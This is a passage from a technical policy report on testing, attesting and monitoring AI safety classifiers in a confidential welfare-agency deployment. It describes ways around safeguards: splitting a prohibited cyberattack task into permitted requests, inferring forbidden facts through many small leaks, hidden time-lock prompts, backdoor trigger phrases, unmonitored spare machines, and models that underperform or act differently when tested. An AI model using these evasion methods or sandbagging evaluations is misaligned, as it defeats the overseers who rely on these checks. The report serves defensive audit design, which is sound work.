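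Trajectory Labs, an outside tester for Anthropic, found something similar in 2026. It spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions eventually led to a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. When the testers stated their overall aim, the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable's help, which would mean the permitted answers added little, but it does not present this as a test result.

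Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that dividing a task also requires the user to know how the parts fit together. For example, a model that will output any letter of the alphabet has not revealed a dangerous recipe, because anyone who could put the letters in order would already have it.

Sometimes a person wants a fact and does not need the model to state it outright. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) calls such people inferential adversaries and measures how much each answer helps them infer the forbidden information. If each of k answers leaks at most ε, the total is at most

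kε + D,

where D allows for answers that reveal more in combination than separately. Suppose each answer about a claimant leaks no more than 0.01 bits about where the claimant lives. Five hundred answers could leak five bits, even if D is zero, and five bits can be enough to pick one address out of 32. A limit on each answer therefore protects the claimant only if something also limits the number of questions or detects patterns across many requests. OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from more than one conversation.

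For "long conversations" in the map, the tester should therefore spread one prohibited task over several conversations and record whether anything in the system connects them. Testing only whether the classifier can read a long text is not strict enough.

### Classifiers that depend on the model's activations

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 also start with a probe of this kind, and OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. In its simplest form, a probe computes

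s = w · h + b,

where h is a list of activations, w gives the weight that the probe attaches to each, and b is a constant. Its builders choose w and b by comparing harmful and harmless exchanges on one particular model.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data, and quantizing it means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. After either change, the same text produces a new list of activations, h′, instead of h. This shifts the probe's score by w · (h′ − h), even though the probe's file and hash have not changed. The shift may be negligible, particularly after light quantization, but confirming that requires a test.

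Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges each follow a bell curve, with averages of 3 and −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is 0. The probe then misses about 2 per cent of harmful exchanges. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 2, it misses about 25 per cent. Its false alarm rate falls from about 2 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, so staff have fewer complaints and the agency may well think that the safeguard has improved. In a two-stage system, the exchanges that the probe missed would never reach the second classifier.

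An operator who cannot decrypt the weights will find it hard to change them secretly, so a change approved by the owner is more likely. The agency might ask for a quantized model that fits on its existing machines, or for permission to add a small file of extra weights trained on its own letters. The owner agrees, builds a new image and accepts its measurement. Every attestation check then passes, although nobody has tested the probe on the altered model. The licence should therefore require the probe and model to be tested together again whenever either changes.

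### Misuse that is newer than the training data

A classifier learns from examples collected before a certain date, so it may miss the new kinds of misuse that people keep inventing. For example, Anthropic's policy now forbids planting misleading material in the sources that AI systems use to answer questions. Few people would have had a reason to do this before the public began asking AI systems for information. A classifier trained on older examples of spam might recognise some of this material, but it isn't safe to assume that it will.

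The agency can also cause this problem. If it introduces a heating grant in October, criminals may be sending false offers of the grant by November. A classifier trained in June has no examples that mention the grant. It may still recognise signs of a scam, such as urgency and a request for bank details, but miss a message that copies the wording of the real scheme.

Anthropic spent several weeks updating its trained biology classifier, which involved rewriting the rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining. A classifier that follows a written policy is quicker to change. Somebody can add a paragraph about the grant in an afternoon, though the owner still has to approve the new image. Each row of the map should therefore include the date of its last test, and a new benefit or tool should prompt another test.

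### What the impossibility results assume

More training data would fill many of these gaps. Two theoretical papers argue that some would remain however good the classifier became, but both rely on assumptions that a drafter should know before citing either paper.

Glukhov and colleagues study filters that judge a text by its meaning. Their first result, on computer code, uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that the theorem does not technically apply to real machines, because it assumes unlimited memory. They add that judging a program's behaviour is still difficult in practice, as decades of work on detecting viruses have shown.

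Their second result applies to outputs of limited length and makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as encryption, to its answer.
- The filter sees only the output and does not know which transformations the user can reverse.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can recover the original.

Suppose the filter permits some text A and forbids some text B. There is a reversible transformation that turns B into A, so when the model outputs A, the user may be able to recover B from it. By the third assumption, the filter must then forbid A as well. The same argument works for every permitted text, so if P is the set of permitted texts and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to the maximum length,

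P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ.

The filter must permit nothing or everything. The proof is valid, but its second assumption is much stricter than the conditions many deployed classifiers face. A classifier that also reads the prompt may see the user asking for a disguised answer. Glukhov and colleagues say their result does not cover such classifiers, although users could still get past them by dividing tasks.

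Prompt filters are the main subject of Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The solution to one such puzzle is

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where r is a random number, t sets how long the puzzle takes, and n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Somebody who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square r and take the remainder t times in a row, and extra computers do not help.

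Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for a puzzle hidden in an innocent-looking prompt, solves it, and uses the solution to decrypt and follow a harmful instruction. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from an ordinary one. The theorem therefore assumes that such puzzles, called time-lock puzzles, exist and that the filter is much weaker than the model. It shows only that some models cannot be protected in this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016.

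A separate theorem covers outputs. For any model, there is another model, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harm is not apparent from the text. The paper's informal example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A benefits recommendation could hide discrimination similarly.

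### Narrow harms and the cost of evasion

Filters can still work for a narrow, well-defined harm. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. If the agency forbids letters that contain another claimant's bank account number, software can compare every number in a draft with the agency's records and catch nearly all accidental disclosures. An employee who persuades the model to disguise the number might still get it out, so the agency can make a stronger claim about preventing accidents than about preventing deliberate theft.

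The theorems rule out only a filter guaranteed to catch every forbidden case under the stated assumptions, so a classifier that misses 5 per cent of the agency's test set is consistent with all of them. Neither paper covers classifiers that read the model's activations. Glukhov and colleagues say they did not consider such methods, and Ball and colleagues' conclusion is about filters without access to the model's internals. Activation classifiers may still be unreliable, and they are the ones that need retesting when the weights change.

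A filter that someone can evade may still be useful if evading it takes a lot of effort. Glukhov and colleagues accept that detection can make attacks harder, but also want other security measures, such as controls on who has access. Each of Trajectory Labs' successes took substantial manual work and applied to only one task. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts about cyberattacks and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. These results suggest that many less determined people would give up, but they don't establish what a better-funded attacker could do.

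How much a jailbreak matters depends on what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks therefore compares what a jailbreak unlocks with the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else found it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak now scores zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

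The agency can use the same reasoning to decide which gaps in its map to close first. If the classifier stops an employee from writing a scam letter, the employee can get a similar one from a free chatbot at home, so better coverage of fraud may prevent little harm. Inferring a claimant's movements requires the claimant's payment records, which should be available only on the agency's systems. Adding a classifier for the tracking row, which has none, would therefore probably prevent more harm than improving the fraud classifier.

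## Tying test results to the attested software

Suppose the licence allows the fraud classifier to miss 5 per cent of prohibited requests, and the model owner reports a miss rate of 3 per cent to the agency. The agency knows the measurement of the software it runs, but nothing connects that measurement to the reported rate. The owner may have tested an older classifier, used a lower threshold, or removed some awkward cases after seeing the results. An attested test runs inside a TEE and produces a signed result that identifies the software and the test data, which makes such substitutions detectable.

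### From configurations to properties

In 2004, two research groups proposed that a computer should attest to a property of its software, such as keeping programs strictly separate from each other, instead of the software's exact hash. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out that a company checking its customers' computers by hash would have to analyse every operating system at every patch level. In practice, it would approve a few mainstream products and shut out the rest. Each patch also changed the hash, which made data locked to the old hash unreadable.

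Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, made a similar proposal at IBM. They pointed out that the checking party has to know the hashes of every acceptable combination of components. If a machine has ten components, each with five acceptable versions, there are nearly ten million combinations.

Both groups' remedy relies on certificates. In Sadeghi and Stüble's version, a trusted third party evaluates a configuration S and signs

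cert(S, P),

which asserts that S has property P. The checking party then asks for P. In one design, the computer's security chip compares the certificate with the configuration it measured and, if they match, signs a statement that contains only P. The checking party learns that the machine has the property, but not which software provides it.

The agency needs this less than a company with millions of customers does. It runs one or two approved images, and Poritz and colleagues accept that plain hash checks can work well on a managed network with few configurations. The benefit for the agency is P itself, because a parliamentary committee can use the statement "this image misses at most 5 per cent of the fraud requests in test set T" but can't interpret a hash of 96 hexadecimal characters.

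The 2004 proposals give little help in establishing P. Sadeghi and Stüble leave the evaluation of properties outside the scope of their paper, and consider it difficult or even impossible in practice to derive properties from a configuration. Poritz and colleagues do usefully point out that a checking party may trust a software distributor to identify which files belong to which product, but not to certify the product's security. Similarly, the agency can take the owner's word that a hash belongs to version 3 of the classifier and still want somebody else to vouch for the miss rate.

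### Computing the property inside a TEE

A classifier's accuracy is the output of a program, so a TEE can compute it and sign it. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system that does this. The TEE loads a model M and a test set D of N labelled examples, and computes the accuracy

a = (1/N) Σ 1[M(x) = y],

where the bracket counts 1 if the model's answer for example x matches the label y. It then signs the hash of M, the hash of D, and a together. Anyone who changes one of the three invalidates the signature. For a safety classifier, the same program could compute the miss rate from the prohibited examples in D and the false alarm rate from the permitted ones.

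Hashing and signing added at most 0.35 per cent to the time an accuracy test took, but the largest model had only about 15 million parameters, and everything ran on ordinary processors. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to large language models on an NVIDIA H100. Its "proof of evaluation" covers the model, the test data, the score and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model), and includes the graphics processor's own attestation.

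The tests covered three language models, using exam questions and German-to-English translation. The proof added between 0.1 and 11 per cent to the running time, compared with running the same test in a TEE on the same machine without the proof. When the test data fitted in protected memory, the proof added at most 2.5 per cent.

The higher figures come from tests that left the data on an ordinary disk. Whoever controls the disk could present one file for hashing and another for the test. The system prevents this by hashing each record dᵢ along with its position i as the test reads it, and multiplying the results:

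H = ∏ h(dᵢ, i).

The product doesn't depend on the order in which the test reads the records, but it changes if somebody replaces a record. This matters for huge training sets, but the agency's few thousand test requests would fit in memory, where a single hash is enough.

The security analysis by Chantasantitam and colleagues excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. An operator that keeps the machine in its own building has the access needed to try one. But a test result applies to a hash rather than a particular machine, so an auditor can run the test somewhere that neither the owner nor the agency controls.

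### Attestable Audits step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure for a model provider and an auditor who distrust each other. The provider won't hand over its weights, and the auditor won't hand over its test questions, because the provider could train the model on them. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the test data.
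2. A TEE starts from a published image, creates a pair of encryption keys, and attests to the image and its public key.
3. The provider checks the attestation and encrypts the model with that key. The auditor does the same with the code and data, so neither party can read what the other sends.
4. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, which prevents that code from tampering with the rest of the TEE. The code outputs a single aggregate result.
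5. The TEE publishes the result in a public log, along with a signed statement containing the hash of the model and the hash of the audit code and data.
6. When somebody wants to use the model, another TEE fetches the statement from the log and hashes the model that the provider loads. If the hashes differ, it shuts down. Otherwise, each answer comes with a statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

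The last step connects the tested model to the one a user reaches. The fifth step needs careful implementation. According to the paper's text, the signed statement binds the test result to the hashes, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes to the attestation function. If the signature doesn't cover the result, someone could publish a better score alongside the signed hashes.

Signing every answer in hardware can be slow. Duddu and colleagues found that it took 23 to 32 milliseconds per prediction, whereas signing with a software key, which the hardware had to attest only once, took less than 5 milliseconds. With the software key, one machine could sign statements for the agency's million daily requests in under an hour and a half. Based on Jin and colleagues' figures for Proof-of-Guardrail, the same number of requests would take 27 hours.

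Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a graphics processor. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, after compressing its weights to 4 bits each. They compared this with the model at 16 bits on an ordinary graphics processor:

| | Compressed model in the TEE | 16-bit model on a graphics processor |
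|---|---|---|
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Running the audit in a TEE on an ordinary processor costs about 48 times as much as using a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 leaves out the TEE, which roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect the ratio to fall to as little as five with graphics processors that support TEEs. At the prototype's prices, 3,000 answers of 100 tokens each would cost the agency only about $17 but take 45 hours.

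Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. The parties can repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and each choose which result to believe, but then one broken TEE is enough to leak the weights and the test data.

For a safeguard, the more serious limitation is that a provider can audit a compressed copy of the model and serve the full version. A signed statement shows that the copy came from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit as a valid approximation. But if a classifier's blocking threshold is 0.5, only one version would block a request that scores 0.51 in one and 0.49 in the other. The licence should therefore require a test of the exact weights that the agency will run.

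The test also has to cover the threshold, policy text, template and routing code. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the signed record covers the scoring rubric and the prompt template as well as the model. It also contains hashes of the original document and the cleaned-up text the model reads. An auditor who tests uploaded files would want both hashes, because faulty text extraction can hide a sentence from the classifier.

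The simplest way to cover everything is probably to start the deployment image itself in a TEE and have an attested test program send it requests over an encrypted connection, as an employee's computer would. The signed result can then include the same measurement that the key service checks.

### How much a clean result supports

If a classifier's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent test cases is

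(1 − p)^n.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For large n, that is approximately 3/n. With no misses in 300 cases, the bound is about 1 per cent, meaning that a classifier with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean result. A bound of 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 cases without a miss. Any misses raise the bound:

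| Misses | Cases | Measured miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 400 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | 300 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

The owner's reported miss rate of 3 per cent, if based on 100 cases, would therefore not show that the software meets the licence's 5 per cent limit. The limit on false alarms is stricter and needs a larger sample. Ten false alarms among 20,000 permitted requests would give an upper bound of 0.085 per cent, just under the 0.1 per cent limit. Permitted requests are plentiful, though, while someone has to write most of the prohibited ones.

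An overall bound can hide weak spots. If 300 cases are spread evenly over four kinds of fraud in three languages, each combination has only 25 cases, and a clean result leaves a bound of about 11 per cent for each. If a tester produces 3,000 requests by rewording 30 scenarios, the requests may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases, for which the bound is nearly 10 per cent.

The bound also assumes that nobody chose among several results. A classifier that misses 1 per cent of requests has a 5 per cent chance of a clean result on 300 fresh cases. An owner who runs 20 such tests has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss a similar problem with signed answers, where a provider could pick its favourite from many runs. They suggest that the checking party issue random challenges that expire. An auditor could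 do the same for tests and record each run in the public log when it starts, so that the owner cannot hide unfavourable runs.

These bounds hold only for requests like those in the test, and an employee who wants a scam letter can write a request unlike any of them. If the classifier fails on every message laid out as spreadsheet cells, and the test set contains no such messages, the classifier can still pass all 3,000 cases. An employee who discovers the flaw will then succeed every time.

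### What red-teaming adds

Red-teamers try to defeat a system's safeguards. They change their approach after each failure, as a determined employee would, so their work helps estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends first turning each rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards that states which attackers it covers. The agency's ban on fraudulent messages might become "the safeguards must prevent an employee with an ordinary account and no technical training from obtaining a message that impersonates an official body". A fraud investigator who is exempt from the classifier would need a separate requirement.

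Developers then list all the safeguards that contribute, including access controls and measures that keep the other safeguards working. The agency's list would include account locks and weekly key renewal. The evidence can come from red-teaming, existing test sets or automated attacks, and the institute recommends that outsiders gather or assess it.

A safety case brings such evidence together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to establish that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Sometimes it can do this without relying on safeguards. If tests show that the agency's model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon, the classifier's miss rate on that term hardly matters.

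*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches the harder argument, which aims to show that a capable model relying on safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. As the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, red-teamers attack the safeguards separately, and the developer combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down. An "uplift model" then combines this estimate with tests of the AI model's dangerous capabilities and assumptions about who might misuse it to estimate how far the safeguards would reduce real-world misuse.

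For the agency, suppose red-teamers need 80 hours to find a reliable way to get scam letters past the classifier, and that 40 employees a year would consider trying. Perhaps one of them would persist for 80 hours. But if that person tells the others, each needs only five minutes. The estimate depends at least as much on guesses about employees as on the red-teaming, so the safety case should state those guesses where people can challenge them.

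Because ways around the safeguards spread, the example safety case also relies on a continuing signal of risk, such as repeated testing or rewards for people who report them. It assumes the developer can respond within a month, a figure it describes as an arbitrary stand-in. The agency could calculate its own figure. If the owner needs ten days to retrain the classifier and five to test it, and machines running the old image stop within another seven, the response takes up to 22 days.

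Attestation can show which software the red-teamers attacked, but not whether they were skilled or tried hard. A licence that requires red-teaming should therefore specify the testers' experience, their hours, the accounts they may use, and whether the system locks them out as it would a real employee.

### Accepting a new measurement

Security patches arrive every few weeks, and each one changes the measurement. Repeating the full set of tests for every patch would be expensive, and it might lead the agency to delay urgent repairs. Sadeghi and Stüble's answer is to let a machine move its keys to a new configuration if a certificate states that the new one has the same property. The licensor has to decide which changes can keep the old test result:

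| Change | What to do before accepting the measurement |
|---|---|
| Operating system or driver patch | Rebuild the image to confirm that the safeguard's files are the same, then replay a few hundred old cases and compare the scores |
| Threshold | Read the new rates from the last result if the audit code reported several thresholds; otherwise test again |
| Routing code | Review the code, test every route to the model, and cut each outside connection to see whether the system still withholds the answer |
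| Classifier weights, policy text or template | Run the full test on cases the owner has not seen, and repeat the red-teaming |
| Main model | Run the full test again if the classifier reads the model's answers or activations |
| New tool, language or file type | Write and run new cases for it |

A test result can also go out of date while the software stays the same. The AI Security Institute lists new ways to get around safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users obtain from a model. So each result should have an expiry date. Sadeghi and Stüble consider short validity periods a simple but unsatisfying way to handle certificates that turn out to be wrong. Short periods should suit the agency better, because its machines must already renew their permission every week, and the key service can refuse to renew it once the test result expires.

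For a change that needs the full test, the parties could proceed as follows:

1. The owner builds the image, lists what changed, and publishes the measurement. From then on it cannot adjust the classifier without starting again.
2. The auditor rebuilds the image and checks the list.
3. The auditor draws test cases from a secret pool and publishes their combined hash.
4. A TEE runs the test and signs both error rates, with the number of cases behind each.
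5. Red-teamers attack the same measurement.
6. If the results meet the licence's limits, both parties approve the new measurement, and the key service sets a date for removing the old one.

An urgent patch could receive provisional acceptance for 14 days while the test runs.

Neither the owner nor the agency should choose the test data alone. The owner wants its classifier to pass, and the agency may prefer a lenient one that its staff rarely notice. An independent auditor could choose the final set from material that both supply. The agency has fraud investigators who know what real scams look like, and it has millions of permitted requests. If the test runs in a TEE, the auditor can measure false alarms on real requests without the owner reading anyone's records, though the agency's staff would have to label the requests first.

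Encryption alone does not keep the test set secret. If the owner could run unlimited tests, it could alter the classifier slightly each time and work out from the scores which cases were in the set. The auditor can prevent this by limiting the number of runs, rounding the published rates, and retiring any case it shows the owner to explain a failure. The UK institute similarly keeps the details of its own evaluation methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to techUK (2024), a trade association.

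Outsiders have difficulty judging test data that is kept secret. The auditor can immediately publish the number of cases for each term and language, then release the whole set after retiring it. Anyone can then hash the released cases and check that they match the hash in the signed result.

### Trust in the choice of test

If the owner picked 3,000 crude scam messages as the test, the hardware would sign a perfect score, and the signature would be as genuine as one for a difficult test. Critics can reasonably object that attested tests replace trust in the code with trust in whoever chose the cases. Researchers largely concede this. Duddu and colleagues rely on outside certifiers to vouch for test data, and write that attestation guarantees "the computations done, not their correctness". In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and regulator must agree on good test data before the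 procedure begins.

But a choice of test is easier to examine than a classifier's weights. A fraud investigator can read 200 test cases in a morning and judge whether they resemble real fraud. Attestation also helps when people disagree about a test. A critic who finds it too easy can run a harder one on software with the same measurement, and the owner cannot dismiss a bad result by claiming it came from another version. The critic needs access to the software to do this, so the licence should let the agency and the auditor run further tests on any version with an accepted measurement.

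People still have to trust the code. A program could classify ordinary requests correctly but release anything that contains a particular twelve-word phrase, and a sample of 3,000 requests would almost certainly not include that phrase. Software might also behave more strictly when it detects a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on language models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A test is harder to detect when the requests sent to the deployment image look like ordinary work, and reviewers can search the routing code for special cases.

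For the classifier's weights, reviewers can instead ask how the owner produced them. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can also sign a proof of training, which links a model to the data and settings that produced it. When they trained GPT-2, a small older model, the proof added at most 5.6 per cent to the training time. An auditor with such a proof could search the classifier's training data for planted phrases and know that the owner had not swapped in a cleaner dataset for the inspection.

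## Detecting prohibited use when prompts are confidential

Tests before deployment estimate how many prohibited requests a classifier will miss. After deployment, staff at an ordinary cloud service find the actual misses by reading logs. Cohere, for example, monitors its shared platform for breaches of its usage policy. It normally deletes prompts and answers after 30 days, but may keep flagged ones longer and let its safety staff read them. In a confidential deployment, the model owner, the operator or both cannot read the traffic. If the agency's classifier misses a request for a scam letter, the answer leaves the TEE encrypted, like every other answer.

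The agency could give the model owner readable logs, but many customers refuse such terms. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The agency also holds diagnoses and bank details that it may have no right to share.

### Who may log what

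In NVIDIA's reference design, logging of prompts and answers should be off by default, according to *Operations and Failure Handling*. The model provider decides which events its software emits, and the platform operator decides whether to collect them. The customer that owns the data decides what operational data anyone may log or keep. So even a daily count of blocked requests requires the model provider to write code that emits the count, and the agency to collect it and pass it on.

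An operator could stop passing on the weekly signed figures. To prevent this, the licence could make each week's key renewal depend on receiving them, so that withholding them would stop the service. AWS applies a similar condition to data retention. It blocks requests to models that require retention if the customer has set its account to keep nothing.

Cohere's Model Vault runs models on servers dedicated to one customer. In its encrypted version, which reverses the agency's arrangement, Cohere manages the service but cannot read the traffic. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that the model's name, response times, throughput, hardware use, and the timing and volume of data remain visible outside the TEE. No support or debugging route bypasses the TEE. Cohere might suspect a stolen account from a burst of traffic at night, but it cannot tell a scam letter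 from a payment notice by the volume of data.

Cohere's usage policy still applies to all of its products. Its bans on phishing, unlawful tracking, and automated decisions about people's access to benefits resemble three of the agency's terms. Cohere may suspend a customer "if we learn" of a violation, and it asks anyone who learns of one to email its safety team. On its shared platform, Cohere grants zero data retention only to enterprise customers who can make additional commitments about their use, because without retained data it cannot monitor misuse "in the same way". Zero retention is the default in both versions of Model Vault, so Cohere depends more there on its customers' promises and on reports from other people.

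Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025), its standard contract for the hosted API, also lets Cohere check compliance without reading prompts, by requiring customers to give it free access to their applications. A similar clause in the agency's licence would let an inspector log in with a test case and see whether the software sends a decision letter before anyone has reviewed it. That would help with the sixth term, on human review, because no monitor on the model server can observe whether the review happens. A Model Vault customer would need to check whether its own contract includes this right.

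### Counts of blocked requests

Publishing a signed daily count of blocks under each term reveals very little about users. At threshold A, the lower of the two considered for the agency, the total for one content term would be about 1,095 a day, made up of 95 prohibited requests and 1,000 permitted ones. Counts help with the terms on weapons and fraud. They could also record how often the software refused a prescribing question because the user had no clinician's credential.

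A count includes only the requests the classifier caught, so it cannot directly show what the classifier missed. If blocks under the fraud term fall by a third, employees may have stopped trying, or they may have found a way around the classifier. A dishonest operator cannot alter a signed count, but could send a thousand fake scam requests a day to hide a drop in blocks.

Detailed counts can also identify people. If only one clinician works at three in the morning, an hourly count of refused prescribing questions records that clinician's behaviour. Daily totals for the whole agency avoid most of this problem.

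### Test requests in the live service

An auditor can also send known prohibited requests to the live service and see which ones it answers. This reveals nothing about real users, because the auditor wrote the requests. An attested test checks the image before the parties accept it, whereas live tests also cover the agency's gateway, the roles it assigns and any exemptions it has granted.

These tests can cover the second to fifth terms wherever a breach is visible to the software. The auditor might ask for a dose from a receptionist's account, request a message impersonating the tax office, or ask where an invented claimant spends the night when no warrant is on file. If the classifier failed to block a test question about biological weapons, the answer could be dangerous, so the auditor should ask about something harmless that the classifier ought to block anyway, such as an invented pathogen.

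The operator can defeat this method by recognising the auditor's accounts and treating them more strictly. The accounts should therefore look like those of ordinary staff, and as few people as possible should know about them. Even then, the results apply only to the kinds of request the auditor sent.

The contract has to permit the tests. Cohere's standard agreement forbids customers from using the API service for benchmarking or to monitor its performance or functionality. Its usage policy forbids jailbreaking, with limited exceptions for research that the company authorises or its disclosure policy allows. A customer who sent scam requests as a test could breach both documents. The agency's licence should name the auditor, permit the tests and exempt the test accounts from penalties.

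### Monitoring code inside the TEE

Software inside the TEE can read the prompts even though the owner cannot. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that misuse can be prevented without giving up privacy. In the design it outlines, every prompt passes through classifiers, and flagged material goes to a second private system that makes the moderation decision under its own privacy rules. The software also adds summaries of its work to a log that nobody can alter without detection.

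An auditor would review the code and check that the hardware attests to it, without reading anyone's prompts. Gloria Z adds that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance. This is attractive for a welfare agency with powers to track claimants.

Unlike a classifier that blocks requests, a monitor can run after a conversation ends and use a larger, slower model, because nobody is waiting for its result. It could help detect requests involving weapons or fraud, and tracking requests that fall outside a signed warrant.

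The licence should define exactly what an alert contains. If an alert names only one of the six terms and one of four levels of urgency, it has 24 possible values and carries less than five bits of information. A written explanation would be more useful to the recipient, but it could include a claimant's diagnosis. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing that would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

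Such monitoring still poses a privacy risk, because once a system can report one kind of prompt, its owner may be tempted to add others. A monitor installed to detect weapons research could later report employees who ask about whistleblowing. Attestation makes the change detectable, but the owner could pressure the agency to accept the new image by refusing to renew the old one. Both parties should therefore have to approve any new kind of alert, and the software should publish how many alerts of each kind it sends.

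False alerts are a more immediate problem. If the monitor raised an alert for every conversation that scores above threshold A, and staff read them all, about 1,000 innocent conversations would lose their confidentiality every day. The timing of even a very short alert can identify someone, and Gloria Z accepts that timing and traffic volume can expose users of encrypted services. For the agency, monitoring inside the TEE seems much better than readable logs if it raises a few alerts a day, but not if it raises a thousand.

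An attested monitor has the same weakness as an attested classifier, because the integrity of a deployment, in Gloria Z's words, "does not say anything about whether the code is policy-adherent".

If the monitor uses the same classifier, threshold and input as the software that blocks requests, it will miss the same five prohibited requests a day. A different model that catches 60 per cent of those five would miss only two. The parties should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate on prohibited requests that got past the first classifier. On a general test set, the monitor could have a very low miss rate even if it caught nothing that the first classifier missed.

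A monitor also covers only the machine it runs on. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine without the monitoring while the first continues to produce valid attestations. At the agency, key release prevents the licensed model from running on the second machine. But the agency could breach the first term by running an openly available model there, and an employee could use that model to write a scam letter.

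Gloria Z suggests detecting such machines by measuring a data centre's power use and network traffic, and by sending random challenges that a machine can answer in time only if it holds the declared model in memory. According to Gloria Z, the wider problem of accounting for all computing has "no settled design". These measures are aimed at international treaties, and a welfare agency may need only an inspector with a list of its servers.

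### Sealed logs

The software could also keep a full log but encrypt it so that nobody can open it alone. For instance, the agency, the owner and an independent auditor could each hold part of a key, and any two of them could together open a record. The licence would list the permitted reasons for opening one, such as a complaint from a bank or an alert from the monitor.

Sealed logs help most with fraud and tracking, where an investigator may need the full request and the surrounding facts. They also help somewhat with checking human review. If the log shows that the model recommended stopping a payment at 10:02 and the agency's records show that the letter went out at 10:03, the review was probably not careful.

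Nobody opens a record without a reason, so a breach that causes no alert or complaint stays hidden. Encryption also does not stop the operator from deleting the log. The measured code can expose gaps in the middle of the log by including in each record a hash of the previous one, and missing records at the end by sending the auditor a signed count of records every day. It can also refuse requests when it cannot write to the log.

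Keeping a log also removes a protection that customers want from confidential computing. Cohere can tell customers that it has no readable prompts to hand over, even if compelled, because it keeps nothing and never has the decryption keys. With a sealed log, a court could order two of the three key holders to open it. The agency can reduce the risk by deleting records after a fixed period, but if the period is short, the records may be gone before anyone discovers the fraud.

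### Patterns across accounts

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons for retaining data temporarily: people can spread misuse over several sessions and accounts, and detecting stolen login details requires a record of normal behaviour. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, and it developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers who could not accept the retention.

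Anthropic planned to introduce this system in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings directly to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review the warnings.

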